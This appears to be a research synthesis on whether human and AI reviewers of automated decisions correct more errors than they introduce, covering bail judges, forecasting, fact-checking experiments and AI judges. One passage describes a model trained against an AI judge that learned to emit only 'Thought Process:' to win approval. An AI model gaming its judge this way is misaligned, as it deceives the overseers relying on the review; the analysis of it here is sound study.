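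| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first and last periods. This trial wasn't randomised either, and some of the less experienced doctors did only a few examinations in the last period. The evidence from colonoscopy is therefore mixed, and it concerns doctors who search with AI's help, which is similar to, but not the same as, reviewing a machine's finished decisions.

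Some regulators require regular practice and testing without waiting for proof that skills have faded. Gan and Gan cite US rules under which nuclear reactor operators must work a minimum number of shifts each quarter to keep their active status, and must pass an operating test every year. An organisation that relies on its reviewers as a backup could make them practise without the automated checker.

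### Do oversight rules legitimise flawed systems?

Governments often let agencies use an algorithm only if a person oversees its decisions. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 such policies and proposals. Green argues that most evidence shows people can't provide the oversight the policies require, so the policies create a false sense of security and make it easier to adopt algorithms that don't deserve trust.

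One of Green's examples is *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2016), in which the state's Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk, when sentencing. The court worried about errors and bias, so it required a list of concerns to accompany the scores and relied on judges to use their discretion. But Green cites research showing that judges often override risk scores in harsher and racially biased ways. Green argues that if the court didn't trust the tool on its own, a judge's oversight was little reason to trust it.

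Suppose an agency will use a system only if at most 1% of its decisions are wrong after review. The system errs in 2% of cases, and the agency assumes reviewers catch 60% of errors, so it expects a final error rate of 0.8% and adopts the system. If they actually catch only 20%, the final rate is 1.6%. If the staff who used to decide these cases erred 1.2% of the time, the agency has made its decisions worse by relying on the review.

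Green also argues that oversight rules shift the blame from the leaders who chose a system to the people who operate it. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed a "horrible investigation". The chief had himself said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. At that error rate, if a reviewer caught 60% of the false matches and wrongly rejected only 3% of the true ones, about nine in ten of the matches they passed would still be false.

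One reply is that an agency can remove much of the false assurance by measuring and publishing its reviewers' catch rate. In the invented example, a published catch rate of 20% would have shown that the system failed the agency's own test. It would also be harder to blame a reviewer for missing an error if the agency already knew that its reviewers missed four out of five errors.

Green proposes that before using an algorithm, an agency should have to justify it in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and have the public review and approve the plan. A published catch rate would supply part of that evidence, but it would be misleading if the agency measured it on errors that were easier to spot than the ones its system makes. It also wouldn't answer Green's objections that rules requiring oversight would weaken leaders' accountability even if the reviewers were reliable,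 and that a government shouldn't use an algorithm that violates fundamental rights, however good the oversight is.

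## Do human reviewers correct more decisions than they spoil?

Green wants agencies to show that a planned review will work before they rely on it. Evidence from real workplaces would not help most agencies show this. In the most careful field study, about nine in ten reviewers did worse than the algorithm they were overruling. Reviewers who improved on an algorithm usually had relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and used that information well.

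### Bail judges

After an arrest in the United States, a judge often decides whether the defendant goes home or waits in jail for trial. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 37,855 such cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest before trial, and recommended release or detention. Judges generally decided before the hearing, based on a short report that included the score, and the hearing usually took less than five minutes. They released 54% of the defendants the algorithm would have detained and detained 12% of those it would have released.

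This is close to a quick review of an automated decision, except that the recommendation had no effect until the judge acted. But the repairs and spoils are hard to count. The court finds out whether a defendant misbehaves only if the judge releases them, so when a judge detains someone whom the algorithm would have released, nobody learns whether that was a repair or a spoil. In the 2022 version of the paper, Angelova and colleagues show that the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anything from 0% to 98%, depending on whether all or none of the detained defendants would have misbehaved.

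Judges also differ in strictness. A strict judge will often override a lenient algorithm, even if they agree on which defendants are riskiest. Angelova and colleagues therefore compare each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. If a judge released 85% of defendants, for example, they ask how many would have misbehaved if the court had released the 85% with the lowest risk scores.

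To answer this, they use the fact that the court's rota assigned judges to cases more or less at random within each shift, so that every judge saw a similar mix of defendants. The method has four steps:

1. Take all the defendants with scores at or below some cutoff.
2. For each judge, plot the share of this group that the judge released against the share of those released who then misbehaved.
3. Fit a line through the 62 points and read off its value at a release rate of 100%. This estimates how the whole group would have behaved, including the people whom judges detained.
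4. Repeat with other cutoffs to get the algorithm's misconduct rate at each release rate.

The defendants whom the judges released misbehaved 2.4 percentage points more often than those the algorithm would have chosen at the same release rates. After an adjustment for chance, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. An estimated 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random, but that estimate has a standard error of 14 points, so the true share could be anywhere from under half to nearly all.

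The judges released about 83 of every 100 defendants, so a difference of 2.4 percentage points means that about two more of those released misbehaved. Because the number of releases is the same in both cases, the judges must also have detained about two more people who would have behaved well. If the right decision is to detain only people who would misbehave, the judges spoiled about four more decisions per 100 than they corrected.

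Among the defendants the judges released, 15.9% misbehaved. If the court had released everyone, an estimated 14.7% would have. Taken literally, this would mean that the detained defendants were less risky than the released ones. The gap is within the margin of error, but there is no sign that the judges were detaining the riskiest defendants.

### What the better judges did differently

The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm, and this wasn't just luck. If a judge's estimated misconduct rate was one point above the algorithm's in the first half of their cases, it was on average about 0.7 points above in the second half.

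Angelova and colleagues divided the judges into a group that probably did worse than the algorithm and a group with a better chance of beating it. The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and at similar risk scores. Experience, gender, race, political party, having a law degree and having been a prosecutor didn't predict which group a judge was in. Judges who had been police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, but this estimate is rough because there were so few judges.

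Both groups also used the algorithm's own inputs in nearly the same way, but they used other facts in the report differently. The weaker judges were more reluctant than the better judges to release people who had no telephone number or an out-of-state address, though neither was much of a predictor of misconduct. They were more willing to release people charged with a violent crime against an adult, which did predict misconduct.

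The researchers then built a statistical model of each group's habits, which predicted the judges' decisions from the algorithm's inputs alone. The better judges outperformed their model, so they must have drawn on useful information when they departed from their habits. The weaker judges did worse than their model, so they would have made better decisions by applying their usual rules and ignoring everything else in the file.

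The weaker judges reacted partly to things that had nothing to do with the defendant. After they heard a case in which police had arrested someone for a serious violent crime while that person was awaiting trial for something else, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The better judges' release rate hardly changed after such cases.

In a survey, the weaker judges gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race when setting money bail, while the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and what the defendant could afford. The researchers could only roughly sort judges into these groups, so the differences suggest but don't prove what makes a good reviewer.

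### Overrides for reasons other than accuracy

The law in this city gives judges little room to detain a low-risk defendant for reasons other than predicted misconduct, since they may consider only facts relevant to that risk. Angelova and colleagues also checked whether other aims could explain their result. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. When they split defendants by race, age, education level and charge, at least 74% of judges did worse in every group. Judges who beat the algorithm on accuracy also tended to have smaller racial gaps in their decisions about defendants who were equally likely to misbehave.

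These checks can't rule out a motive that affects all kinds of cases, such as fear of blame. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges up for re-election became much more likely just before the vote to follow a recommendation to detain. They returned to their usual behavior soon afterwards, and misconduct hardly changed in the meantime.

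Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compares bail cases in which judges received a recommendation with cases in which they didn't. A lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30–40% more common in marginal cases. The results are consistent with the idea that a recommendation, apart from any information it carries, changes the personal consequences a judge can expect from a decision. A judge who releases someone on the algorithm's advice can point to that advice if things go wrong.

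If an organisation punishes reviewers for approving wrong decisions but not for overturning right ones, they will probably overturn too many. The override rate therefore partly reflects how the organisation assigns blame.

### A child-welfare score with faulty inputs

The best field evidence in favour of human reviewers comes from a software fault at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff there decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016 they have seen a risk score from 1 to 20, which a model calculates from public records. The riskiest cases are labelled "mandatory", and staff can decide not to investigate them only with a supervisor's approval.

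For a time, a glitch gave the model wrong inputs, often a zero where the family had a record. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later recalculated what the scores should have been in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, so they could see what staff had done when the score on the screen was wrong.

Staff were good at spotting scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and around 30% of the others. These choices were sensible, because more than half of the underscored cases they investigated led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others. When a case should have carried the mandatory label, staff were about equally likely to investigate it whatever score they saw, even a score more than 12 points too low.

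They were worse at spotting scores that were too high. They declined to investigate 43% of the cases mistakenly labelled mandatory, compared with 34% of all cases with that label.

The glitch was an unusually favourable test of human review. Staff could still open the county's records, which contained the facts the model had failed to read, and they had learned to do the job before the score existed. The model's errors therefore had little effect on the information they used. Staff who had only ever worked with the score might have done worse. The staff could also correct a bad score without realising that anything was wrong, just by reading the file as they always had.

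The study doesn't show whether staff corrected more decisions than they spoiled. De-Arteaga and colleagues treat the recalculated score as correct, but it is only a prediction, and staff may have good reasons to depart from it, such as what the caller said or a recent investigation of the same family. Most of the displayed scores were also right or nearly right, so the staff's skill with large errors is little evidence of how they handled the good scores.

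### Manual adjustments to demand forecasts

Companies often use a computer to forecast a product's sales, and a planner then adjusts the forecast by hand. Researchers have studied these adjustments for decades. Once the sales figures arrive, they can check whether the computer's forecast or the planner's was closer, whereas the bail study had missing outcomes.

Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, examined more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies and concluded that planners made too many adjustments. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, found that upward adjustments were much less likely to improve accuracy than downward ones. Planners also more often raised a forecast they should have lowered than the reverse, which suggests a general bias towards optimism.

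*Forecast value added in demand planning* (2025) confirmed this with about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Downward adjustments, particularly large ones, typically helped, while upward adjustments were more likely to do harm. Adjustments improved accuracy and reduced bias for just over half of the products.

A reviewer who adjusts a forecast in the right direction can still make it less accurate by changing it too much, which can't happen when overriding a yes/no decision. Suppose the computer forecasts sales of 100 units and the true figure turns out to be 110. A planner who raises the forecast to 115 cuts the error from 10 units to 5, but one who raises it to 130 increases the error to 20.

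The size of an adjustment matters because it is a clue to the planner's reasons. OTexts' *Judgmental adjustments*, a chapter of an online forecasting textbook, advises people to adjust only if they have important information that the model lacks, and says that large adjustments therefore seem the most accurate. A planner who knows about a coming promotion will make a large adjustment, while one who just feels that the forecast looks a bit low will make a small one and has little to gain from it.

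The 2025 analysis found only weak evidence that planners made good use of information the computer didn't have. They seemed to respond to cues that were irrelevant or not very informative. Goodwin and Fildes mention that a large error in the previous forecast can prompt an adjustment. This resembles the weaker judges' reaction to an alarming case, since one large error doesn't show that the next forecast is wrong.

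Companies can get some of the benefit of planners' judgement with less of the harm. In the 2025 analysis, statistically correcting for the planners' biases made their adjusted forecasts more accurate. *Light-touch forecasting* (2025) reports that planners are bad at judging how large an upward adjustment should be, and proposes a method that requires less of them. The method performed about as well as more traditional ones and took 38% less planning time in an online experiment.

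### Fact-checking with an AI model's probability

The field studies mostly can't show how a reviewer's performance depends on the machine's confidence. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky tested this directly in an experiment for *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), and extended it to newer AI models in August 2026.

In the first stage, 1,501 Americans each judged whether 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia were true or false. About 65% were true. Participants saw the probability that each statement was true according to GPT-4o, a leading AI model when the experiment took place in 2024. The researchers had calibrated these probabilities, so about 70% of the statements marked 70% were true. Participants could search the web, earned 35 cents for each correct answer and learned the truth after every statement. They took 46.8 seconds per statement on average.

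They got 73.5% right. Someone who always picked the answer that the AI considered more likely would have got 73.3%. But this near-tie is an average of gains on some statements and losses on others:

| AI's probability that the statement is true | Accuracy of the AI alone | Accuracy of people who saw the probability | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% | −3 |
| 50% | 50% | 62% | +12 |
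| 57% | 57% | 64% | +7 |
| 81% | 81% | 79% | −2 |

People did worse than the AI alone when its probability was below 0.33 or above 0.69, and better in between. The participants saw a probability rather than a finished decision, so they were not quite reviewers. But if we treat the AI's more likely answer as the automated decision, the last column shows repairs minus spoils per 100 statements. A reviewer who sees only the word "false", without a probability, might defer to the AI more or less than these people did.

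Participants also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it as certainly true than when the AI gave it a 50% chance of being true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that this drop in effort made very little difference to the quality of people's own evidence, except on statements that the AI rated as probably false. The drop therefore probably explains little of the participants' losses.

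The larger problem was overconfidence. Of the statements that participants called definitely false, 29% were true. The researchers estimate that participants would have gained 1.7 points of accuracy by trusting their own evidence only as much as was warranted, but just 0.1 points by giving the AI's probability the correct weight. This suggests that if reviewers are rushing through the machine's most confident decisions, making them less sure of themselves when they disagree with it would do more good than telling them to slow down.

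In the second stage, about 2,000 other people judged statements under five arrangements. The last column below shows the average human time per statement, including statements the AI decided.

| Who decides | What people see | Accuracy | Human seconds per statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | The overall share of true statements | 68.9% | 48 |
| People | The AI's probability | 72.3% | 45 |
| People | One of three rough probabilities | 72.5% | 45 |
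| AI if confident, otherwise people | The average probability for the statements left to them | 74.7% | 16 |
| AI if confident, otherwise people | The AI's probability | 74.9% | 20 |

The AI's help raised people's accuracy by more than three percentage points, but people who had the final say on every case still did about a point worse than the AI alone, which scored 73.3%. When the AI decided the cases where its confidence was high and people decided the rest, accuracy rose to 74.9%, 1.6 points above the AI alone, and people spent less than half as much time. For every 1,000 statements, their work added 16 right answers and took 5.6 hours, or about 21 minutes per extra right answer.

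Agarwal and colleagues then estimated what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. They assumed that people would respond to a given probability as they had before, and recruited no new participants.

| AI model | AI alone | People decide everything | Best mix | Share of statements left to people in the best mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.3% | 74.1% | 75.7% | 45.5% |
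| GPT-5.6 Sol with web search | 86.4% | 83.0% | 86.7% | 13.9% |

The same people who would slightly improve on the older model would lower the newer model's accuracy by more than three points. Even the best mix would gain almost nothing over using GPT-5.6 Sol alone. The model is probably more accurate than these figures indicate, because some of the answers in the database are wrong. The researchers checked 20 of its apparent errors by hand and found that 12 were due to an incorrect or ambiguous label.

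### Why people miss rare errors

Most reviewers don't see a probability for each case. They learn from experience how often the machine makes mistakes, and if mistakes are rare, they may catch a smaller share of them.

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In the best-known demonstration, from 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues asked people to look for tools in cluttered images. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. In a test published in 2013, researchers found the same effect in a breast-cancer clinic. Over nine months, they slipped 50 X-rays with known cancers into the normal workload, and the radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When radiologists read the same X-rays in a separate session in which half of the cases were cancers, they missed only 12%.

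One cause is that people stop looking sooner, which can be reasonable because the best checking time in Lijo's model also gets shorter as errors become rarer. The other cause is that people require stronger evidence before they object, which lowers the catch rate even if they look just as long.

A standard model from signal detection theory shows how large the second effect can be. Suppose each case gives the reviewer an impression of how suspicious it is, in the form of a number. For right decisions, the number follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For wrong decisions, the curve has the same shape but an average of *d*, which measures the reviewer's skill. If repairs and spoils matter equally, the reviewer should object when the number exceeds

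threshold = *d* / 2 + ln((1 − *p*) / *p*) / *d*

At this threshold, the machine is equally likely to be right or wrong. The second term grows as *p*, the machine's error rate, falls. The table gives the results for a reviewer with *d* = 2.

| Error rate | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Repairs per 10,000 | Spoils per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% | 16% | 4,207 | 793 |
| 10% | 46% | 1.8% | 461 | 161 |
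| 2% | 17% | 0.2% | 34 | 16 |

The reviewer is equally skilled and careful in every row, but the catch rate falls from 84% to 17% because a reviewer who knows that the machine is nearly always right should not act on most mild suspicions. Even in the last row, the reviewer corrects more decisions than they spoil, though the net gain is only 18 decisions in 10,000.

This reviewer behaves ideally when a missed error and a false alarm do equal harm. When a missed error does much more harm, as in cancer screening, the threshold should be lower, and a reviewer who sets it only by how rare errors are will miss too many of them.

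A reviewer who simply stops paying attention is worse, because the catch rate may fall while the false-alarm rate does not. If the reviewer's catch rate in the original example fell from 60% to 30% and the false-alarm rate stayed at 3%, the break-even error rate would rise from 4.8% to 9.1%.

Most of the evidence comes from people searching images, often without seeing a machine's answer. Someone reading claim files has more information to go on, so the size of the effect may be quite different. But the evidence is still a good reason not to assume that a catch rate measured in a test with many errors will hold when errors are rare.

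### Laboratory experiments up to 2023

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, in which people made decisions with an AI system's help. It measured differences with Hedges' *g*, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores.

On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). The result depended heavily on which one that was:

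| Better alone | Combination compared with the better one (*g*) |
|---|---|
| Human | +0.46 |
| AI | −0.54 |

People made the final decision with more than 95% of the AI systems in these experiments, so the bottom row is evidence against having people review a machine that already outperforms them. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at judging when to trust themselves. In one set of experiments, an AI system was right 73% of the time at both spotting fake hotel reviews and identifying birds. People got 55% of the hotel reviews right alone and 69% with the AI, which is less than the AI alone. They got 81% of the birds right alone and 90% with the AI.

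These results are now mainly of historical interest. The AI systems were much weaker than today's, so the top row describes fewer and fewer tasks. Most of the experiments also used laboratory tasks, which may differ from the cases a claims office or court handles.

The experiments may also have been unfair to people. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the 74 papers behind the analysis and found that only 10 told participants, in at least some conditions, whether each answer was right. The typical experiment was a single session of 30 cases with no practice, so people had little chance to learn when to trust the AI.

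Results were somewhat better in the experiments with feedback, though the difference could be due to chance. The difference was clearer when the AI also explained its answers. With explanations but no feedback, people with AI did worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, they tended to do better (*g* = 0.30), although the true effect could be zero judging by that estimate alone. No experiment varied only the feedback, so other differences between the experiments could explain the pattern.

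Agarwal and colleagues' participants saw the right answer after every statement, but even with this feedback they did worse than the AI when it was confident. Bail judges have even less chance to learn from their mistakes, because they never find out whether someone they jailed would have behaved well.

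## Do AI reviewers correct more decisions than they spoil?

An AI reviewer usually costs so little that an organisation can have it check every decision. The cost *c* is then negligible in the formula for the gain per decision, and the gain depends mainly on whether the errors the reviewer corrects outweigh the correct decisions it spoils.

An AI model that checks a million decisions with a false-alarm rate of 3% will still raise about 30,000 false alarms if nearly all the decisions are right. Each one either spoils a decision or takes up somebody's time. The reviewer may also miss the same kinds of errors that the machine makes, especially if both are the same model.

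False alarms determined whether review improved accuracy in the experiment by Bui and Mai described earlier. The two reviewers, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini, were equally accurate alone and repaired nearly the same number of Claude Haiku 5.5's answers. But Claude Haiku 4.5 spoiled almost twice as many, so it lowered accuracy while GPT-5.4-mini raised it. Both had many errors to repair because the experiment used questions that between 10% and 85% of a panel of 79 models could answer. GPT-5.4-mini repaired 43% of the wrong answers and spoiled 8% of the right ones. At those rates, if only 2% of decisions were wrong, it would repair 87 in every 10,000 and spoil 823.

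Review did not always help. When Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the answers, none of the three reviewers improved on its 80.3% accuracy. When GPT-5.4-mini wrote them, the most helpful reviewer added 0.4 points, while the reviewer that scored highest when working alone lowered accuracy from 80.3% to 75.5%.

A bad reviewer can still help if the first answers are bad enough. Bui and Mai had a very small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, calculate statistics from 512 short tables and then check its own answers. Only 154 of the first answers (30%) were right. With one set of instructions, the model spoiled 65 of those right answers (42%) but repaired 79 wrong ones, a net gain of 14 right answers.

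### False alarms when errors are rare

In the restaurant experiment by Chen and colleagues, some recommendations came with a trace, a purported account of how the first model reached its answer. Averaged over the five AI reviewers, a detailed trace cut the share of missed errors from 1.4% to zero but raised the false-alarm rate from 39% to 60%. Among 1,000 recommendations, half of them flawed, that means seven fewer missed errors and 105 more false alarms. Chen and colleagues conclude that the trace is worthwhile only if a missed error is about 15 times as harmful as a false alarm.

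They don't calculate the result for a system that is usually right. The last two rows of this table extend their figures to a system where only 2% of recommendations are flawed, assuming the rates stay the same.

| Per 1,000 recommendations | Missed errors | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Half flawed, no trace | 7 | 195 |
| Half flawed, detailed trace | 0 | 300 |
| 2% flawed, no trace | 0.3 | 382 |
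| 2% flawed, detailed trace | 0 | 588 |

At a 2% error rate, a missed error would have to do about 735 times as much harm as a false alarm for the trace to be worthwhile. The ratio is very rough because the 1.4% comes from only about four missed errors in 285 judgments. Even without a trace, about 95% of these reviewers' objections would be mistaken at a 2% error rate.

In about 60% of the false alarms, the reviewer's stated reason was that it couldn't tell which restaurant a piece of evidence was about. When Chen and colleagues labelled the evidence with the restaurant's name, the three most affected reviewers' false-alarm rates under the most elaborate trace fell by 21 to 32 points. Their rates still rose as the trace grew more detailed, so an organisation may do better to remove the trace before the review. The two Claude Opus models responded much less to the trace, with or without labels.

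Confidence ratings would not have exposed the mistakes of the worst reviewer, Qwen3-Next-80B. Its confidence averaged 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it rightly accepted one.

The experiment used only 19 tasks, and the evidence of each error was in view. A detailed trace might help a reviewer find a better-hidden error or distract the reviewer from it.

A false alarm does the most damage when nothing can replace the rejected work. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) analysed an AI reviewer that checked an AI agent's fixes for real software faults. Submitting one fix per fault without review solved 32.5% of the faults. Submitting only the fixes that the reviewer accepted solved 25.1%, so the reviewer rejected about 23% of the correct fixes. These figures leave out the benefit of stopping wrong fixes, and a wrong fix may matter more to a company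 than an unsolved fault. When the agent made several attempts at each fault, another fix could replace a rejected one, and Iyengar's planning method did use the reviewer.

### Review by the same model or a different one

The simplest arrangement is to ask a model to check its own work. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang et al., 2023) found that this lowered accuracy when the model got no outside feedback. The models of the time often changed right answers to wrong ones when asked to look again.

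Later training gave models more practice at catching mistakes. In 2024 Kumar and colleagues trained models to correct themselves using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. Developers also commonly have a program check a model's final answer and reward the model if the answer is correct. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) describes this method as the basis of most open reasoning models. A model trained this way earns a reward if it catches a mistake before it finishes.

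Some recent models do benefit from a second look, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in the simulation test described earlier. Training in self-correction may explain only part of the improvement, because models have changed in many other ways since 2023.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared same-model and cross-model review. Claude Opus 4.6 had produced 30 pieces of code, technical documents and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. The same model and three others then reviewed them.

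| Reviewer | Planted errors found | Findings that matched a planted error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, new session | 27.1% | 31.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, second pass in the same session | 22.7% | 21.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 38.4% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.9% | 30.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.0% | 35.1% |

The second pass began with a suggestion that the model might have missed something. On a score that combines the two columns, it was the only arrangement that did significantly worse than a new session with the same model.

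Song counted 374 true findings and 1,106 false ones in the same-model reviews, and 771 true and 1,988 false in the cross-model reviews. Because the numbers of reviews differ, only the ratios are comparable. There were about 3.0 false findings for every true one with the same model and 2.6 with a different one. If each false finding took a person five minutes to dismiss, that would be about 15 minutes per true finding with the same model and 13 with a different one. The real figures may be lower, because Song counted genuine faults as false findings if nobody had planted them.

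A second model was more useful for finding additional errors. One review by Claude in a new session and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the planted errors, while two reviews by Claude found 42.7%. But of 145 errors, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be due to chance. Much of the gain may therefore come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer than Claude, rather than from using two different models.

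The scoring may also have disadvantaged Claude, because Song's software matched findings to errors partly by Korean keywords, and 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in the first run were in English.

Reviewers that use a different model also raise false alarms of their own. By a rough keyword count, 9% of the false findings in cross-model reviews came from gaps in the reviewer's knowledge, mostly claims that a tool or feature didn't exist. A reviewer older than the system it checks could make this mistake often. But in Tanveer's mathematics test, the reviewer from a different model family raised far fewer false alarms than the model that reviewed itself.

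### Why extra votes add little

Since AI reviews are cheap, an organisation might buy nine of them and follow the majority. How much this helps depends on how often the reviewers make the same mistakes. If *k* reviewers' errors have an average correlation of ρ (rho), a standard formula gives the number of independent reviewers they are worth:

effective number of reviewers = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × ρ)

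*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured a correlation of 0.39 among the errors of nine AI judges, which makes the nine about as informative as 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item.

Choosing more varied judges may help only a little. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones, and that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed didn't eliminate the shared errors.

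Iyengar measured the effect of extra votes with judges picked at random from eight AI models. The first test used answers to MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. The last row below is calculated with a repair chance of 1.

| | One vote | Majority of nine votes |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 49.3% | 46.6% |
| False-alarm rate | 6.9% | 4.5% |
| Break-even error rate | 12.3% | 8.8% |

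The catch rate fell because a majority vote amplifies whichever verdict is already most common among the judges. A third of the wrong answers were approved by at least six of the eight judges, and for these, adding votes made a wrong approval more certain. The judges' false alarms also partly overlapped. If the votes had been independent, a majority vote of nine would have cut the false-alarm rate to below 0.02%.

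Iyengar used the votes to choose among several candidate solutions to each problem. Using nine votes instead of one changed the share of problems solved by between −0.3 and +0.1 percentage points. An organisation that overturned a decision after every objection would benefit more from the extra votes, because they removed about a third of the false alarms. It would need nine times as many reviews to lower the break-even error rate from 12.3% to 8.8%.

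The votes were more useful on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Nine votes let through a quarter fewer wrong answers than one vote and accepted slightly more right ones. The share of questions solved rose by 1.2 points with four candidate answers per question and by 4.8 points with 64. An organisation therefore can't tell from the number of judges, or from how often they agree, whether extra votes are worth adding.

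### Why stronger models' errors are harder to catch

An AI reviewer can catch a smaller share of errors when the system it checks improves. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge one another's answers. Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions by the weak Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B.

Weak models often make errors that are visible on the surface, such as contradicting themselves. A strong model is more likely to miss a case early on and then reason consistently from there, so the whole solution looks sound. Zhou and colleagues checked this explanation by having another AI model look for surface errors, which were less common in the stronger models' solutions.

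Fixed software tests have a similar weakness. Iyengar compared programs written by 17 models for a standard set of programming problems. The tests passed 1.5% of the faulty programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o.

If a catch rate falls from 68% to 17%, the false-alarm rate must also fall by a factor of four to keep the break-even error rate the same. Zhou and colleagues found that reviewers accepted more of the stronger models' right answers, but the change was fairly small. A stronger model also leaves fewer errors to repair, which is the base-rate effect described earlier. The models in this study date from 2024 and 2025. Newer reviewers catch more, but they also have stronger models to check.

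Hard cases can also lead AI reviewers to reject right answers. Reviewers often solve the problem themselves and compare answers, and they may get a hard problem wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite figures from the same study, in which reviewers rejected right answers 0.6% of the time on the easiest quarter of problems and 49% of the time on the hardest quarter. An organisation that sends only its hardest cases to an AI reviewer should therefore expect many more false alarms than it saw in a test on typical cases.

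Training can make errors even harder to catch if it rewards the drafting model for winning the reviewer's approval. Gupta and Joshi describe a model trained with an AI judge that tended to accept answers with certain opening phrases. Eventually 94% of the model's outputs were just "Thought Process:". A company that uses one AI model both to train a system and to review its decisions could miss the errors that the training encouraged.

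### How much an AI reviewer chooses to check

An AI reviewer that can look things up also has to decide when to stop. Lijo tested this by giving Claude Sonnet 5.5 briefs like those in the over-trust experiment, but told it the true error rate. Checking all nine figures was worthwhile at error rates above 4.5%.

| Error rate | What the reviewer did |
|---|---|
| 2% | Checked nothing in about three quarters of reviews |
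| 5% | Checked every figure in 54% of reviews |
| 10% or more | Checked every figure in every review |

The reviewer sensibly switched from no check to a full one near the break-even point. A partial check would sometimes have been better, but the reviewer made either no lookups or all nine in 96% of reviews. A single lookup caught about a third of the planted errors because the reviewer was good at guessing where to look. At an error rate of 5%, making one lookup would have saved about four minutes per brief compared with making none or all nine, counting the harm from missed errors.

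This was one model following explicit prices, so others may behave differently. The stated error rate and costs largely determined how much this reviewer checked, and an organisation that doesn't state them may pay for a full check of work that doesn't need one.

Lijo had Claude Haiku 5.5 draft 20 briefs and gave them to Claude Sonnet 5.5 to review, without telling it anything about Haiku's record. Sonnet checked every figure in all 20 and corrected nothing, because there were no errors. Sonnet also made no errors when it wrote the briefs by itself. Drafting and review together cost 2.2 times as much as that and took 3.2 times as long.

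## Which decisions should be reviewed, and what should follow when a reviewer objects?

Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked every figure in 20 briefs that contained no errors. An organisation can avoid some of this wasted checking by reviewing only the decisions most likely to be wrong. Many systems help identify these by giving each decision a confidence, the system's own estimate of the probability that the decision is right. In the fact-checking experiment described earlier, accepting the AI's most confident answers without review gave better results than having people decide everything.

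### Routing by confidence

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out the best rule for a machine that may decline to decide. If a wrong answer causes a loss of *L* and declining causes a loss of *c*, the machine should decline whenever its answer has less than a 1 − *c*/*L* chance of being right. If the loss from declining is a fifth of the loss from an error, the threshold is 80%. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, the difference between an 88% and a 96% chance of being right then doesn't matter, because the machine should answer in both cases.

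Chow's rule puts a fixed price on every declined case, as if somebody then always decided it correctly. Lonkar adds the reviewer's mistakes. Let *q* be the chance that the decision is right, and *e* the error rate left after review. Then

expected loss without a review = (1 − *q*) × *L*

expected loss with a review = *c* + *e* × *L*

The review is worth doing if the second is smaller, which means

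*q* < 1 − *e* − *c*/*L*

Suppose software reads invoices, checking a field costs $1, and 1% of fields are still wrong after a check.

| Field | Loss from an error | Review if confidence is below |
|---|---|---|
| Amount to pay | $400 | 98.75% |
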